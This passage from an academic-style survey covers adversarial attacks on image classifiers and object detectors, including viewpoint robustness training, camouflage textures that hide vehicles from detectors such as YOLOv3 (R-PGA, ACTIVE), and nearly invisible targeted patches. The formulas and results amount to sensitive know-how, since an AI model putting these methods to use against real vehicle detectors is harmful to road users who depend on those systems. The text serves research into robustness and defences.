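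The penalty reduced errors on the worst-case versions of CIFAR-10 images by about 20% in relative terms, for example from 20 errors in 100 images to 16, without extra computation. The transformations were rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels.

In a test they describe as preliminary, Xu and Singh tried a similar defence against their own attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on universal perturbations that survive transformation, which reduced the attack's success by their two-step measure to 0.4%. Standard adversarial training, which prepares a separate perturbation for each image, reduced it to 0.2%. But the new method left the classifier more accurate on ordinary images, at 90.1% rather than 83.5%, and training took 12 minutes instead of 48.

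Neither defence deals with a camera that moves around a solid object, because rotating a flat photograph can't reveal the object's other side. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, addressed this with viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT). They describe a viewpoint $v$ by six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position, and solve

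$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p(v_i)} \left[\mathbb{E}_{p(v_i)}\big[L(f_W(\mathcal{R}(v_i)), y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p(v_i))\right].$$

Here $W$ contains the classifier's weights and $\mathcal{R}(v_i)$ is a picture of object $i$ from viewpoint $v_i$. For each object, the inner step searches for a distribution $p(v_i)$ of viewpoints from which the classifier mislabels it. The entropy $H$ is larger when the distribution is more spread out, so including it keeps the search from settling on a single bad view. The outer step then trains the classifier on pictures from these viewpoints.

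The pictures come from a neural radiance field, a model that learns from photographs of an object to render it from new positions. An object may have several separate ranges of bad viewpoints, so Ruan and colleagues represent $p(v_i)$ as a mixture of bell curves. They call this search GMVFool and report that it is 160 times as fast as an earlier method, ViewFool, which used a single bell curve.

Two shortcuts make the training practical. After an initial search over all objects, each round updates the viewpoints for only some objects in each category. The training also sometimes uses viewpoints found for another object of the same kind, because views that fool a classifier on one sofa tend to fool it on other sofas. Sharing viewpoints this way adds variety and reduces overfitting.

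Ruan and colleagues mixed pictures of 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet categories with ordinary photographs. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and on the bad viewpoints that GMVFool found.

| Training | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, bad viewpoints | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, bad viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| With random viewpoints | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
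| VIAT with GMVFool | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Random viewpoints alone provided about half of the improvement for ResNet-50 and 70% for ViT-B/16. Searching for bad viewpoints provided the rest, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Most of the added work comes earlier, when developers must collect pictures of each training object from many sides, build a radiance field for each one, and spend what Ruan and colleagues call a considerable amount of time on the initial search.

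They also adapted a method for certifying a classifier's answer. It averages the classifier's output over random viewpoints close to the current one, drawn from a bell curve of width $\sigma$. If the leading label has an average probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the answer stays the same for any change of viewpoint no larger than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

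where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is about $1.28\sigma$. In practice, random sampling supplies the probabilities, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. It also requires a model that can render the object from nearby viewpoints, which a car does not have when it first sees a sign.

In these experiments, the adversary chose only the camera's position and did not alter the object. A classifier that recognises an ordinary turtle from every side could still label a patterned one as a rifle.

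## Patterned vehicles in relit 3D scenes: viewpoint, distance and illumination together

A car is harder to disguise than a turtle because a camera may see it from any side, near or far, in noon sun, fog or darkness, and its glossy body reflects the light differently each time. Earlier attacks on vehicles mostly ignored or simplified lighting. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to handle all of these conditions at once. They built a 3D model of a vehicle from photographs, changed the light on it in software, and optimised a pattern for the bodywork that makes detectors miss the vehicle.

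### From importance maps to shared patterns

The turtle's designers used a simple differentiable renderer, which passes gradients from the picture back to the texture. By 2021, researchers were using purpose-built neural renderers and looking for patterns that would also work on models they couldn't access.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, reasoned that different models rely on similar parts of a picture, so a pattern that disrupts this reliance should mislead many of them. They computed an importance map, which estimates how much each region contributes to the model's prediction, and treated each group of touching pixels above a threshold as one region. They then minimised

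$$\mathcal{L}_d = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{G_k}{N - N_k},$$

where $G_k$ is the total importance in region $k$, $N_k$ is the number of pixels in it and $N$ is the number in the whole map. In a map of 100 pixels, a single region of 20 pixels with an importance of 0.8 each gives $16/80 = 0.2$. If the pattern breaks it into two regions of 5 pixels with an importance of 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.026.

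A second loss kept the pattern close to a chosen picture, such as a smiling face, so that it would look like ordinary decoration. In a survey of 106 people, 60.4% found the result natural-looking, compared with about 40% for three earlier methods. Even with almost no adversarial change, the face lowered the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-152, from 73.5% to 47.9%. The full attack lowered it to 32.5%. On 144 photographs of a toy car, the attack reduced the precision of Faster R-CNN from 68.1% to 44.4%, but it reduced the precision of the newer YOLOv5 only from 100% to 92.4%.

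Each of these patterns fitted one car, because software normally wraps a texture around a shape using a map made for that shape. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead projected a repeating texture onto the vehicle from three directions, which works for any shape. It optimised one texture over five types of car to lower the detector's confidence in every class, not just "car", so that the vehicle would go undetected instead of getting another label.

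Their renderer was a neural network trained on images from the driving simulator CARLA to reproduce how a texture looks on a car with shadows and reflections. To test how much the renderer mattered, they rendered four patterns, each optimised with its own renderer, in CARLA's full graphics engine. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision (AP), which combines how many of the cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A lower AP means a stronger attack, and AP on the unaltered car was 99.6%.

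| Pattern | AP in its own renderer | AP in the full engine |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Attention Suppression (2021) | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| FCA, covering the whole car (2022) | 52.1% | 92.3% |
| DTA, an earlier method by the same team (2022) | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 1.3% | 7.3% |

Suryanto and colleagues noticed that reflections hid most of the first two patterns. The renderer used to make those patterns could not represent reflections, so a pattern can fail because of its renderer, even before it is printed.

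The ACTIVE texture reduced YOLOv7's AP from 92.5% to 41.6% on five cars not used in the optimisation, while a random pattern reduced it only to 85.7%. A random pattern had a larger effect on another detector, Deformable DETR, where it reduced the AP from 83.8% to 47.8%, more than half of the reduction that ACTIVE achieved there.

*PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked the detector's internal representation of the picture as well as its output. It pushed the representation of the patterned car away from that of the ordinary car and towards that of the same scene without the car. To imitate distance, it shrank the training pictures and used a generative model to fill in the missing surroundings. To imitate lighting, it changed the pictures' brightness.

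### A car made of soft blobs

Lou and colleagues replaced such adjustments with a physical model of the vehicle. They started with photographs from many sides and fitted a 3D Gaussian splatting model, which represents an object as a large set of soft, semi-transparent blobs. The strength of a blob at point $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})\right),$$

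where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is its centre and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ describes its size, stretch and orientation. The strength is 1 at the centre and fades smoothly outwards. Each blob also has an opacity and a colour.

To draw a picture, the software projects every blob onto the image as a soft ellipse and blends the ellipses from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

$$C = \sum_i c_i \, \alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - \alpha_j),$$

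where $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th blob from the front and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. Suppose the front blob has a brightness of 0.2 and an opacity of 0.6, the blob behind it has a brightness of 0.8 and an opacity of 0.5, and the background is black. The pixel's brightness is then $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.28$. Brightening the front blob by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the pixel, and brightening the other adds 0.02. The software can compute these effects for every blob and pixel, which provides the gradient the attack needs. It also draws faster than the neural radiance fields used in viewpoint training, which matters for an optimisation of 20,000 steps.

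In ordinary splatting, a blob's colour can change with the viewing direction, which allows the model to reproduce highlights. This is a problem for an attacker because the optimiser can give a door one pattern from the front and another from the side, which a sticker cannot reproduce. Lou and colleagues had found this inconsistency in PGA, their own earlier method.

### Separating paint from light

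A relightable model stores the surface's own colour, called its albedo, separately from the light that falls on it. Each blob also has a roughness, a value for how metallic it is, and a normal, which is the direction the surface faces. The light it sends towards the camera in direction $\omega_o$ is

$$L_o(\omega_o) = \int_\Omega f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o) \, L_i(\omega_i) \, (\omega_i \cdot \mathbf{n}) \, d\omega_i.$$

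The integral adds up the light arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ above the surface. $L_i$ is the amount of light arriving from each direction, and the factor $\omega_i \cdot \mathbf{n}$ reduces it when it arrives at an angle to the normal $\mathbf{n}$, by half at 60°. $f_r$ describes how the surface reflects light and depends on the albedo, roughness and metallic value.

Most of the arriving light comes from an environment map, a picture of the light from all directions around the car. The model adds an estimate of the light reflected from nearby surfaces. To simulate dusk, the software swaps the environment map without changing the car. The attack changes only the albedo, so the pattern does not change with the viewing angle.

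Relighting a 3D scene differs from adding or multiplying brightness, the method used in the turtle experiment. Suppose a car's roof and door both have matte stripes with albedos of 0.8 and 0.2. At noon the roof receives 1.0 unit of light and the door 0.3, and in the evening these amounts are reversed.

| Panel | Stripes at noon | Stripes in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.24 and 0.06 |
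| Door | 0.24 and 0.06 | 0.80 and 0.20 |

Turning the first picture into the second would require multiplying the roof's brightness by 0.3 and the door's by about 3.3, which no single change of brightness can do. Glare can also reduce contrast. If the sky's reflection adds 0.5 to stripes that would otherwise appear as 0.8 and 0.2, the camera clips the brighter stripes at its maximum of 1.0 and records the darker ones as 0.7, which halves the difference between them.

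Simple adjustments can still make an attack much more effective. When Suryanto and colleagues added random changes in brightness, contrast, size and position to a basic version of their method, YOLOv3's AP fell from 60.1% to 38.9%. They did not test the brightness changes separately.

R-PGA models lighting physically only on the vehicle. When Lou and colleagues tried to separate surface colour from lighting across the whole street, the reconstruction failed because too few photographs covered the edges of the scene. Instead, a generative model redraws the background to match the new lighting, and R-PGA then pastes the vehicle on top. In the formula as published, the parts of the vehicle outside the patterned area keep the pixels of the original photograph. The background model was also trained on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images, so the method still depends on the kind of simulator that its designers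 criticise as unrealistic.

### Sampling the hard views more often

Each simulated view has a configuration $c = (\phi, \theta, d, E)$. The pitch $\phi$ is how steeply the camera looks down, the azimuth $\theta$ is the side it looks from, $d$ is its distance and $E$ is the environment map. Plain EOT would solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{a}} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{C}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{det}(\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{a}, c))\right],$$

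where $\mathbf{a}$ is the albedo, $\mathcal{C}$ is the transformation distribution and $\mathcal{R}$ draws the full picture. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{det}$ is the detector's confidence that the box closest to the real vehicle contains a car.

Before moving away from this average, Lou and colleagues plotted the views in which three earlier EOT patterns failed, and found similar problem areas for all three. They attribute this to the car's shape and its unpatterned parts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one such area in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. The patterns they tested did well in views of the front, rear and roof, but most earlier ones did much worse when a low camera viewed the side of the car, where more of the unpatterned surface is visible.

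R-PGA therefore samples difficult views more often. It divides the range of configurations into bins and gives each bin a difficulty score $s_i$, initially 10. After testing a view from bin $i$, it updates the score and then chooses the next bin with probability $P(c_i)$:

$$s_i \leftarrow 0.5\, s_i + 0.5\, \mathcal{L}_{curr}, \qquad P(c_i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{curr}$ is the loss just measured, and $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strong the preference is. If a bin's measured loss stays at 0.4, its stored value drops from 10 to 5.2, 2.8 and 1.6 over three visits. After the first visit, the bin is over 100 times less likely to be sampled than an unvisited one, so the method covers the whole range before it concentrates on the views where the attack still fails.

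The paper connects this rule to worst-case optimisation. Sampling each bin in proportion to $e^{\mathcal{L}_i/\tau}$ follows, on average, the gradient of

$$J = \tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{q} e^{\mathcal{L}_i/\tau}, \qquad \max_i \mathcal{L}_i \le J \le \max_i \mathcal{L}_i + \tau \log q,$$

where $q$ is the number of bins. Lowering $J$ lowers a ceiling on the worst loss, without the separate search for bad views that MaxOT runs at each step.

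In practice the connection is loose. The proof uses each bin's current loss, while the method uses a smoothed record of losses from earlier versions of the pattern. The preference for hard views also becomes mild after the initial exploration. If each loss is a single confidence between 0 and 1, the hardest bin is at most 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as the easiest. With 1,000 bins, the ceiling could be as much as 6.9 above the worst loss, which can't exceed 1. R-PGA is then closer to a weighted average than to a true worst-case search.

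### Tests in the simulator

For a fair comparison with earlier methods, Lou and colleagues used CARLA pictures both to reconstruct the car and to test the patterns. The test covered six kinds of weather and light, distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres, ten pitch angles from level to straight above, and views at every 20° around the car, for a total of 4,320 pictures per pattern. They had white-box access to YOLOv3 and used the other five detectors only for testing. The table gives the AP.

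| Pattern | YOLOv3 | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | Deformable DETR | PVT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 74.0% | 57.1% | 62.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 63.0% |
| ACTIVE | 19.3% | 37.5% | 14.6% | 18.4% | 21.8% | 41.6% | 25.5% |
| PGA | 3.2% | 30.2% | 6.2% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 33.8% | 15.7% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 13.1% | 3.9% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| R-PGA | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 25.2% | 6.8% |

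RAUCA-E2E is a 2025 method that includes simulated weather. The last column is the plain average of the six results. For some of the rival patterns, the paper reports lower averages than its own detector results give.

R-PGA did best on every detector. It barely improved on PGA for YOLOv3, and most of its advantage over PGA came from detectors it had not been optimised against. Lou and colleagues also compared the patterns separately by weather, distance, pitch and azimuth, and report that R-PGA was consistently ahead. Its loss was lower than that of the other methods and varied less across camera angles.

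They did not test a random pattern, so it is unknown how much of the effect any busy print would have produced. YOLOv3's low AP on the unaltered car also shows how hard some of these views are without an attack.

Removing one component at a time gave these results:

| Version of R-PGA | YOLOv3 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Without hard-view sampling | 6.5% | 9.7% |
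| Without the repainted background | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Without the relightable model | 8.2% | 12.6% |

The relightable model contributed most. Even without hard-view sampling, R-PGA had a lower average than any rival, so the improvement came more from better simulation than from departing from EOT. But removing the relightable model removes both the changes of light and the guarantee that the pattern has the same colour from every side, so the test can't separate their effects. The reconstruction images, the background model and the test all came from CARLA, which probably favours the method.

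### Detectors that the attacker has not used

R-PGA hid the car almost completely from four of the five unseen detectors but was much less effective against PVT, which uses a transformer rather than a convolutional network like YOLOv3's. Against two larger detectors, it reduced the AP only from 89.9% to 74.2% (DINO) and from 93.9% to 67.5% (GLIP). The best rival pattern was within 3 percentage points of R-PGA on each of these two.

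The detector used in the optimisation also matters. When Zhang and colleagues optimised their pattern on Faster R-CNN, it succeeded against Deformable DETR in 99.9% of simulated pictures but against YOLOv5 in only 36.7%.

Liu and colleagues therefore optimised one pattern against several detectors together. To choose them, they compared gradients. For detectors $a$ and $b$ with gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$, they computed

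$$S = \frac{\langle g_a, g_b \rangle}{\|g_a\| \, \|g_b\|},$$

which is 1 when both detectors call for the same change to the pattern and −1 when they call for opposite changes. They started with the least similar pair and kept adding the detector that differed most from those already chosen. The final set was YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

Misleading different detectors often requires conflicting changes to the texture, and the detector with the largest gradient can outweigh the rest. If two perpendicular gradients have lengths 10 and 1, for example, the second barely affects the direction of their sum. Liu and colleagues divided the texture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. In each square, they made the detectors' gradients perpendicular and equal in length, then added them with more weight on the detectors that were harder to mislead.

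A physically based renderer modeled direct and reflected light, and the pattern was then tested in CARLA and on a 1:18 model car. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the vehicle fell below 50%.

| Detectors | Simulation | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four used in the optimisation | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Unseen convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Unseen transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

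The success rate was higher on the unseen detectors than on the four the attack used. The selection method may explain this, since it favours detectors that differ from the rest, and these may be harder to mislead.

Patterns optimised on YOLOv3 or Swin-T alone did poorly against very different detectors such as ConvNeXt, even with the same renderer. Optimising on two similar detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, was also far less effective than optimising on two dissimilar ones. Attack performance improved steadily from two detectors to four, but a fifth added little. Several older attacks improved when the researchers moved them to their renderer, but they still did worse than the new attack.

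The approach also extends to models that label every pixel. Liu and colleagues optimised a pattern against Swin-T together with one such model, KNet. The pattern reduced Swin-T's AP from 93.8% to 46.6%, and the overlap between KNet's predicted car region and the true one from 83.8% to 37.9%. The overlap fell less, from 84.4% to 63.2%, for SAN, a pixel-labelling model the attack had not used.

### Scale models and full-size vehicles

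Lou and colleagues printed their pattern and five earlier ones as stickers for a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They took about 1,200 photographs of each version from all sides, at pitch angles of 30° and 60° and distances of 20 to 50 centimetres, which correspond to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car. The table shows YOLOv3's AP in three kinds of light.

| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
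|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| DTA | 78.7% | 80.4% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| GRAC | 61.4% | 45.0% | 81.6% | 62.7% |
| GCAC | 63.5% | 23.5% | 81.5% | 56.2% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36.1% | 22.1% | 45.3% | 34.5% |
| ACTIVE | 34.7% | 24.3% | 39.6% | 32.8% |
| R-PGA | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% | 28.4% |

R-PGA was the most effective pattern in each kind of light, but its lead was small. The paper reports a lead of 6.1 percentage points over RAUCA-E2E, which it describes as the best competitor. But ACTIVE, from 2023, did better than RAUCA-E2E and trailed R-PGA by 4.4 points.

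R-PGA's AP varied more between normal and low light than ACTIVE's did, by 17.9 points compared with 15.3. The photographs therefore don't confirm that detailed relighting makes a pattern less sensitive to light than a neural renderer with random brightness changes does. The test also left out PGA, so it can't show how much relighting improved on the team's earlier method. The paper does not break down the photographic results by viewpoint or distance.

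The digital-to-physical gap is hard to estimate from any of these studies because their photographs and simulated images show different scenes.

| Study | Model car | Measure | Simulation | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suryanto and colleagues | 1:10 | AP, YOLOv3 | 19.5% | 8.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 | Success, unseen convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Lou and colleagues | 1:24 | AP, YOLOv3 | 2.3% | 28.4% |
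| Zhang and colleagues | 1:64 | Success, YOLOv3 | 96.7% | 75.2% |

Three of the attacks were weaker in photographs, losing about 9 to 26 points. The ACTIVE texture seems to have been stronger, perhaps because the simulated test included more views in which the attack tends to fail. Liu and colleagues attribute their loss mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the place where they took the photographs. Zhang and colleagues concede that their method can't handle how the pattern blurs as the camera moves away.

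Expressing each attack's effect as a share of the unaltered car's AP roughly corrects the comparison by Lou and colleagues for the difficulty of the scenes. R-PGA removed 96% of that AP in simulation and 69% in the photographs, while ACTIVE removed 63% and 64%. R-PGA's large advantage in simulation therefore mostly disappeared on the model car, although its designers built it to bring simulation closer to reality.

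None of these five studies tested a full-size vehicle, and Wang and colleagues left that to future work. A model car can fill as much of the picture as a real one, so it is a reasonable test of shape and viewing angle. It is a weaker test of outdoor conditions because indoor light on a small model differs from sunlight on a street, half a metre of air contains almost no haze, and the matte film Liu and colleagues printed on reflects less than car paint. Reflections hid the early patterns when Suryanto and colleagues moved them to a better renderer.

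## An invisible patch: using sensitivity maps to place and limit changes

The patterns on these vehicles are easy to see. Researchers who wanted a change to stay hidden have usually limited its size with a norm that weights every pixel equally, but people notice changes more easily in some parts of an image than in others. A faint mark that stands out on a white wall can go unnoticed on gravel, because variation in the surroundings hides small changes. Vision researchers call this contrast masking.

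In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) used contrast masking to decide which pixels an attack should change. To illustrate the idea, they changed ten pixels by the same amount in two places in a photograph. The changes were hard to find on a cluttered desk but noticeable on a plain black bag.

### Measuring how well a pixel hides a change

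For each pixel $x_i$, Luo and colleagues take the surrounding block $S_i$ of $n$ by $n$ pixels and compute its standard deviation. With $\mu$ for the block's average value,

$$SD(x_i) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{x_k \in S_i} (x_k - \mu)^2}, \qquad Sen(x_i) = \frac{1}{SD(x_i)}.$$

With $n = 3$, the block contains the pixel and its eight neighbours. $Sen$ is the sensitivity, and its values for all the pixels form a sensitivity map. A high value means that a person would easily notice a change there. The visibility of a whole perturbation is the sum

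$$D(X^*, X) = \sum_i \delta_i \, Sen(x_i),$$

where $X$ is the original image, $X^*$ is the altered one and $\delta_i$ is the size of the change to pixel $i$.

The formula has two weaknesses. In a perfectly flat area the standard deviation is zero, so the sensitivity is infinite. A block that straddles a sharp edge has a high standard deviation and therefore a low sensitivity, although people notice changes at edges more readily than in texture. A later method, described below, corrects both.

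### A lead over the runner-up

Luo and colleagues also wanted the wrong label to survive noise and compression. They argued that a high probability for the target label $t$ isn't enough and that its lead over the next label matters too:

$$Gap(X^*) = P_t - \max_{i \neq t} P_i.$$

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives the target label "ship" a probability of 0.6. If the other nine labels share the remaining 0.4 equally, the gap between "ship" and the next most likely label is about 0.56. If "dog" has all of the remaining 0.4, the gap is only 0.2, and a smaller disturbance can make "dog" the top label. The researchers show two altered versions of one picture, each labelled "ship" with a probability of 0.6. After JPEG compression, the version with the larger gap was still labelled "ship", with a probability of 0.5. The other was labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.52, and its probability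 for "ship" had fallen to 0.36.

The maximum is awkward for an optimiser because it has no usable derivative where two labels tie. They replaced it with

$$\max_i P_i \approx \frac{1}{k} \log \sum_i e^{kP_i},$$

the same kind of function that appears in R-PGA's ceiling on the worst loss. For probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, it gives 0.84 when $k = 1$ and 0.2000005 when $k = 100$, so a large $k$ makes the approximation very close. The attack then maximises the gap while keeping $D$ below a limit, $D_{max}$, that the attacker chooses for the image.

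### Which pixel to change first

Testing every combination of pixels would take too long. Even choosing the best 10 pixels out of 100 means comparing about 17 trillion sets. Luo and colleagues instead gave each pixel a perturbation priority,

$$\text{Priority}(x_i) = \frac{\nabla_{x_i} Gap(X^*)}{Sen(x_i)},$$

which is the gain in the gap for each unit of visibility. Their algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best step available each time without planning ahead. In each round, it computes the priorities, sorts them, and changes the 20 highest-ranked pixels by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then updates $D$ and repeats until the perturbation reaches the visibility limit.

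Take one pixel in a smooth area and one in a textured area, with a visibility budget of 0.5 to spend on either.

| | Smooth pixel | Textured pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity | 50 | 5 |
| Gradient of the gap | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Priority | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Visibility of one step of 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Steps within the budget | 1 | 10 |
| Total gain in the gap | 0.004 | 0.010 |

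An attack that followed the gradient alone would start with the smooth pixel, where each step has four times the effect. The greedy algorithm starts with the textured pixel, because ten hidden steps there achieve more than one visible step on the smooth pixel. The last row assumes a constant gradient, whereas the algorithm recomputes it every round.

### Noise and compression in 2018

Luo and colleagues tested their method on two sets of tiny images (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10), with white-box access and randomly chosen target labels. They compared it with the original attack by Szegedy's team (L-BFGS), an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, and JSMA, which changes a few pixels by as much as possible.

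When each attack stopped at its first success, their method had the lowest weighted distance on CIFAR-10, at 52, and JSMA had the highest, at 92. This is weak evidence of invisibility, since their method was designed to keep this distance low and the other attacks were not. The paper included sample images for readers to compare but reported no test with observers.

For the robustness tests, they gave every method the same limit of $D_{max} = 70$, which they judged unlikely to attract attention. They took the CIFAR-10 images on which an attack had succeeded, added random noise, and counted how many kept the target label.

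| Standard deviation of the noise | 2018 method | JSMA | L-BFGS | Iterative fast gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| 0.15 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
| 0.25 | 62.0% | 33.2% | 28.6% | 21.5% |

After JPEG compression, 76% of their images kept the target label, compared with 52.3% for the iterative fast gradient method.

JSMA produced the most visible changes but was the second most robust attack. Luo and colleagues explain that a few large changes tolerate noise better than many small ones spread over the image. Their own method also changes selected pixels, but in places where a large change is harder to see.

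These results are now mainly of historical interest. The CIFAR-10 classifier was only 84% accurate, the images were 32 pixels across, and the experiments ran entirely in software. Random noise is also an easier test than a change of distance, because it doesn't merge neighbouring pixels.

### Where the model is vulnerable

Patch placement has to account for the model's sensitivity as well as a person's, because a patch hidden in an irrelevant corner may not affect the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) addressed the model's sensitivity in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*. The "perceptual sensitivity" in their title is that of the attacked network, so the map they used is an importance map.

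They computed it with Grad-CAM, a method for finding the regions behind a classifier's answer. Inside the network, each feature map $A^k$ is a grid that records where the image contains some feature. Grad-CAM measures how strongly each feature map affects the score $s_y$ of label $y$, then adds the maps up with these weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{uv} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad J_y = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

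Here $u$ and $v$ are the height and width of the grid. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only regions that support the label remain.

The patch itself comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator receives a seed patch, such as a hand-drawn scrawl, and redraws it. The discriminator tries to distinguish images with the patch from clean ones, and the generator learns to make this difficult. The full objective is

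$$\min_G \max_D \; L_{GAN} + \lambda L_{patch} + \gamma L_{adv}.$$

$L_{GAN}$ is the loss from training the two networks against each other, and $L_{patch}$ measures the distance between the redrawn patch and its seed. $L_{adv}$ is the log-probability of the correct label, so lowering it produces an untargeted attack. Once trained, the generator can make new patches without further access to the target model.

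Liu and colleagues put scrawls on traffic signs, with each patch covering about 1.6% of the image. With an unaltered scrawl, the classifier was 85.6% accurate. As training distorted the scrawl more, accuracy fell to 12.5%, 10.9%, 7.8% and 1.5%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came with the least distorted of these patches, and lowering it further required a less natural scrawl.

An inconspicuous scrawl is still perceptible. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) judges these scrawl patches less realistic than real scrawls, and *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) criticises GAN-based patches in general for adapting poorly to complex scenes. In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) tried to blend the patch into its background. They placed it where the model was vulnerable, then used several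 generators and discriminators to refine it from coarse shapes to fine detail. Their evaluation included human observers and a physical demonstration, but the attack was untargeted.

### Combining the two maps

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, set out to make a patch that people can't see and that still produces a chosen label. IAP stands for "invisible adversarial patch". It places the patch where the total ratio of importance to sensitivity is highest:

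$$G(i, j) = \sum_{k,l} \frac{J_y(i+k, \, j+l)}{Sens(i+k, \, j+l)}.$$

The sum covers every pixel of a patch whose corner is at $(i, j)$, and $J_y$ is the Grad-CAM map for the correct label. Sliding the patch across the image gives a score for each position.

Their sensitivity map repairs the weak spots of the 2018 version:

$$Sens = \frac{1}{\sigma + \lambda}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\min(\sigma^x, \sigma^y)}.$$

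The small constant $\lambda$ prevents division by zero. The terms $\sigma^x$ and $\sigma^y$ measure the variation among neighbouring pixels along the horizontal and vertical axes, averaged over the colour channels. At a vertical edge, brightness varies from left to right but hardly changes up and down. The minimum of $\sigma^x$ and $\sigma^y$ is then close to zero, so the map marks the edge as sensitive.

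Suppose a smooth area has a variation of 0.02 in both directions and a textured area 0.20. Ignoring $\lambda$, their sensitivities are about 7.1 and 2.2. Three possible positions might then score as follows for each pixel:

| Position | Importance | Sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth part of the object | 0.9 | 7.1 | 0.13 |
| Textured background | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| Textured part of the object | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.22 |

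IAP would choose the textured part of the object, though it is not the most important region or the only one that can hide a change.

### Keeping each pixel's colour

The patch starts as an exact copy of the pixels it covers. The optimisation then lowers

$$L = w_1 \, CE(\hat{x}, y_t) - w_2 \, CE(\hat{x}, y) + w_3 \, D(x, \hat{x}),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the altered image, $y_t$ is the target label and $y$ the correct one. $CE$ is the usual classifier loss, so the first term makes the target label more likely and the second makes the correct label less likely. $D$ is the average change in the patch, weighted by sensitivity, and the three weights $w$ set the balance.

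Dutta and Zhang also changed the step that updates the patch $\delta$:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta \, \overline{\nabla} L \cdot \frac{\delta_t}{Sens}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\overline{\nabla} L$ is the gradient averaged over the red, green and blue channels. Because the step is proportional to the pixel's current value, it multiplies all three channels by the same factor. For example, a pixel with values (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) might become (0.66, 0.33, 0.11), which is brighter but has the same base colour. An ordinary gradient step could raise the red and lower the blue, a colour change that people notice more easily. Dividing by $Sens$ makes the steps larger in textured areas.

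Under this rule, a completely black pixel can never change, since any multiple of zero is zero. A pixel can also become much brighter or darker than its neighbours, because the update ignores them. Dutta and Zhang list this as a limitation.

### What observers noticed

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each category, with white-box access and "toaster" as the target label. The patch covered 14% of the image, about nine times the share covered by the scrawls on traffic signs. Optimisation stopped when the model was 90% confident in the target label or after 1,000 steps.

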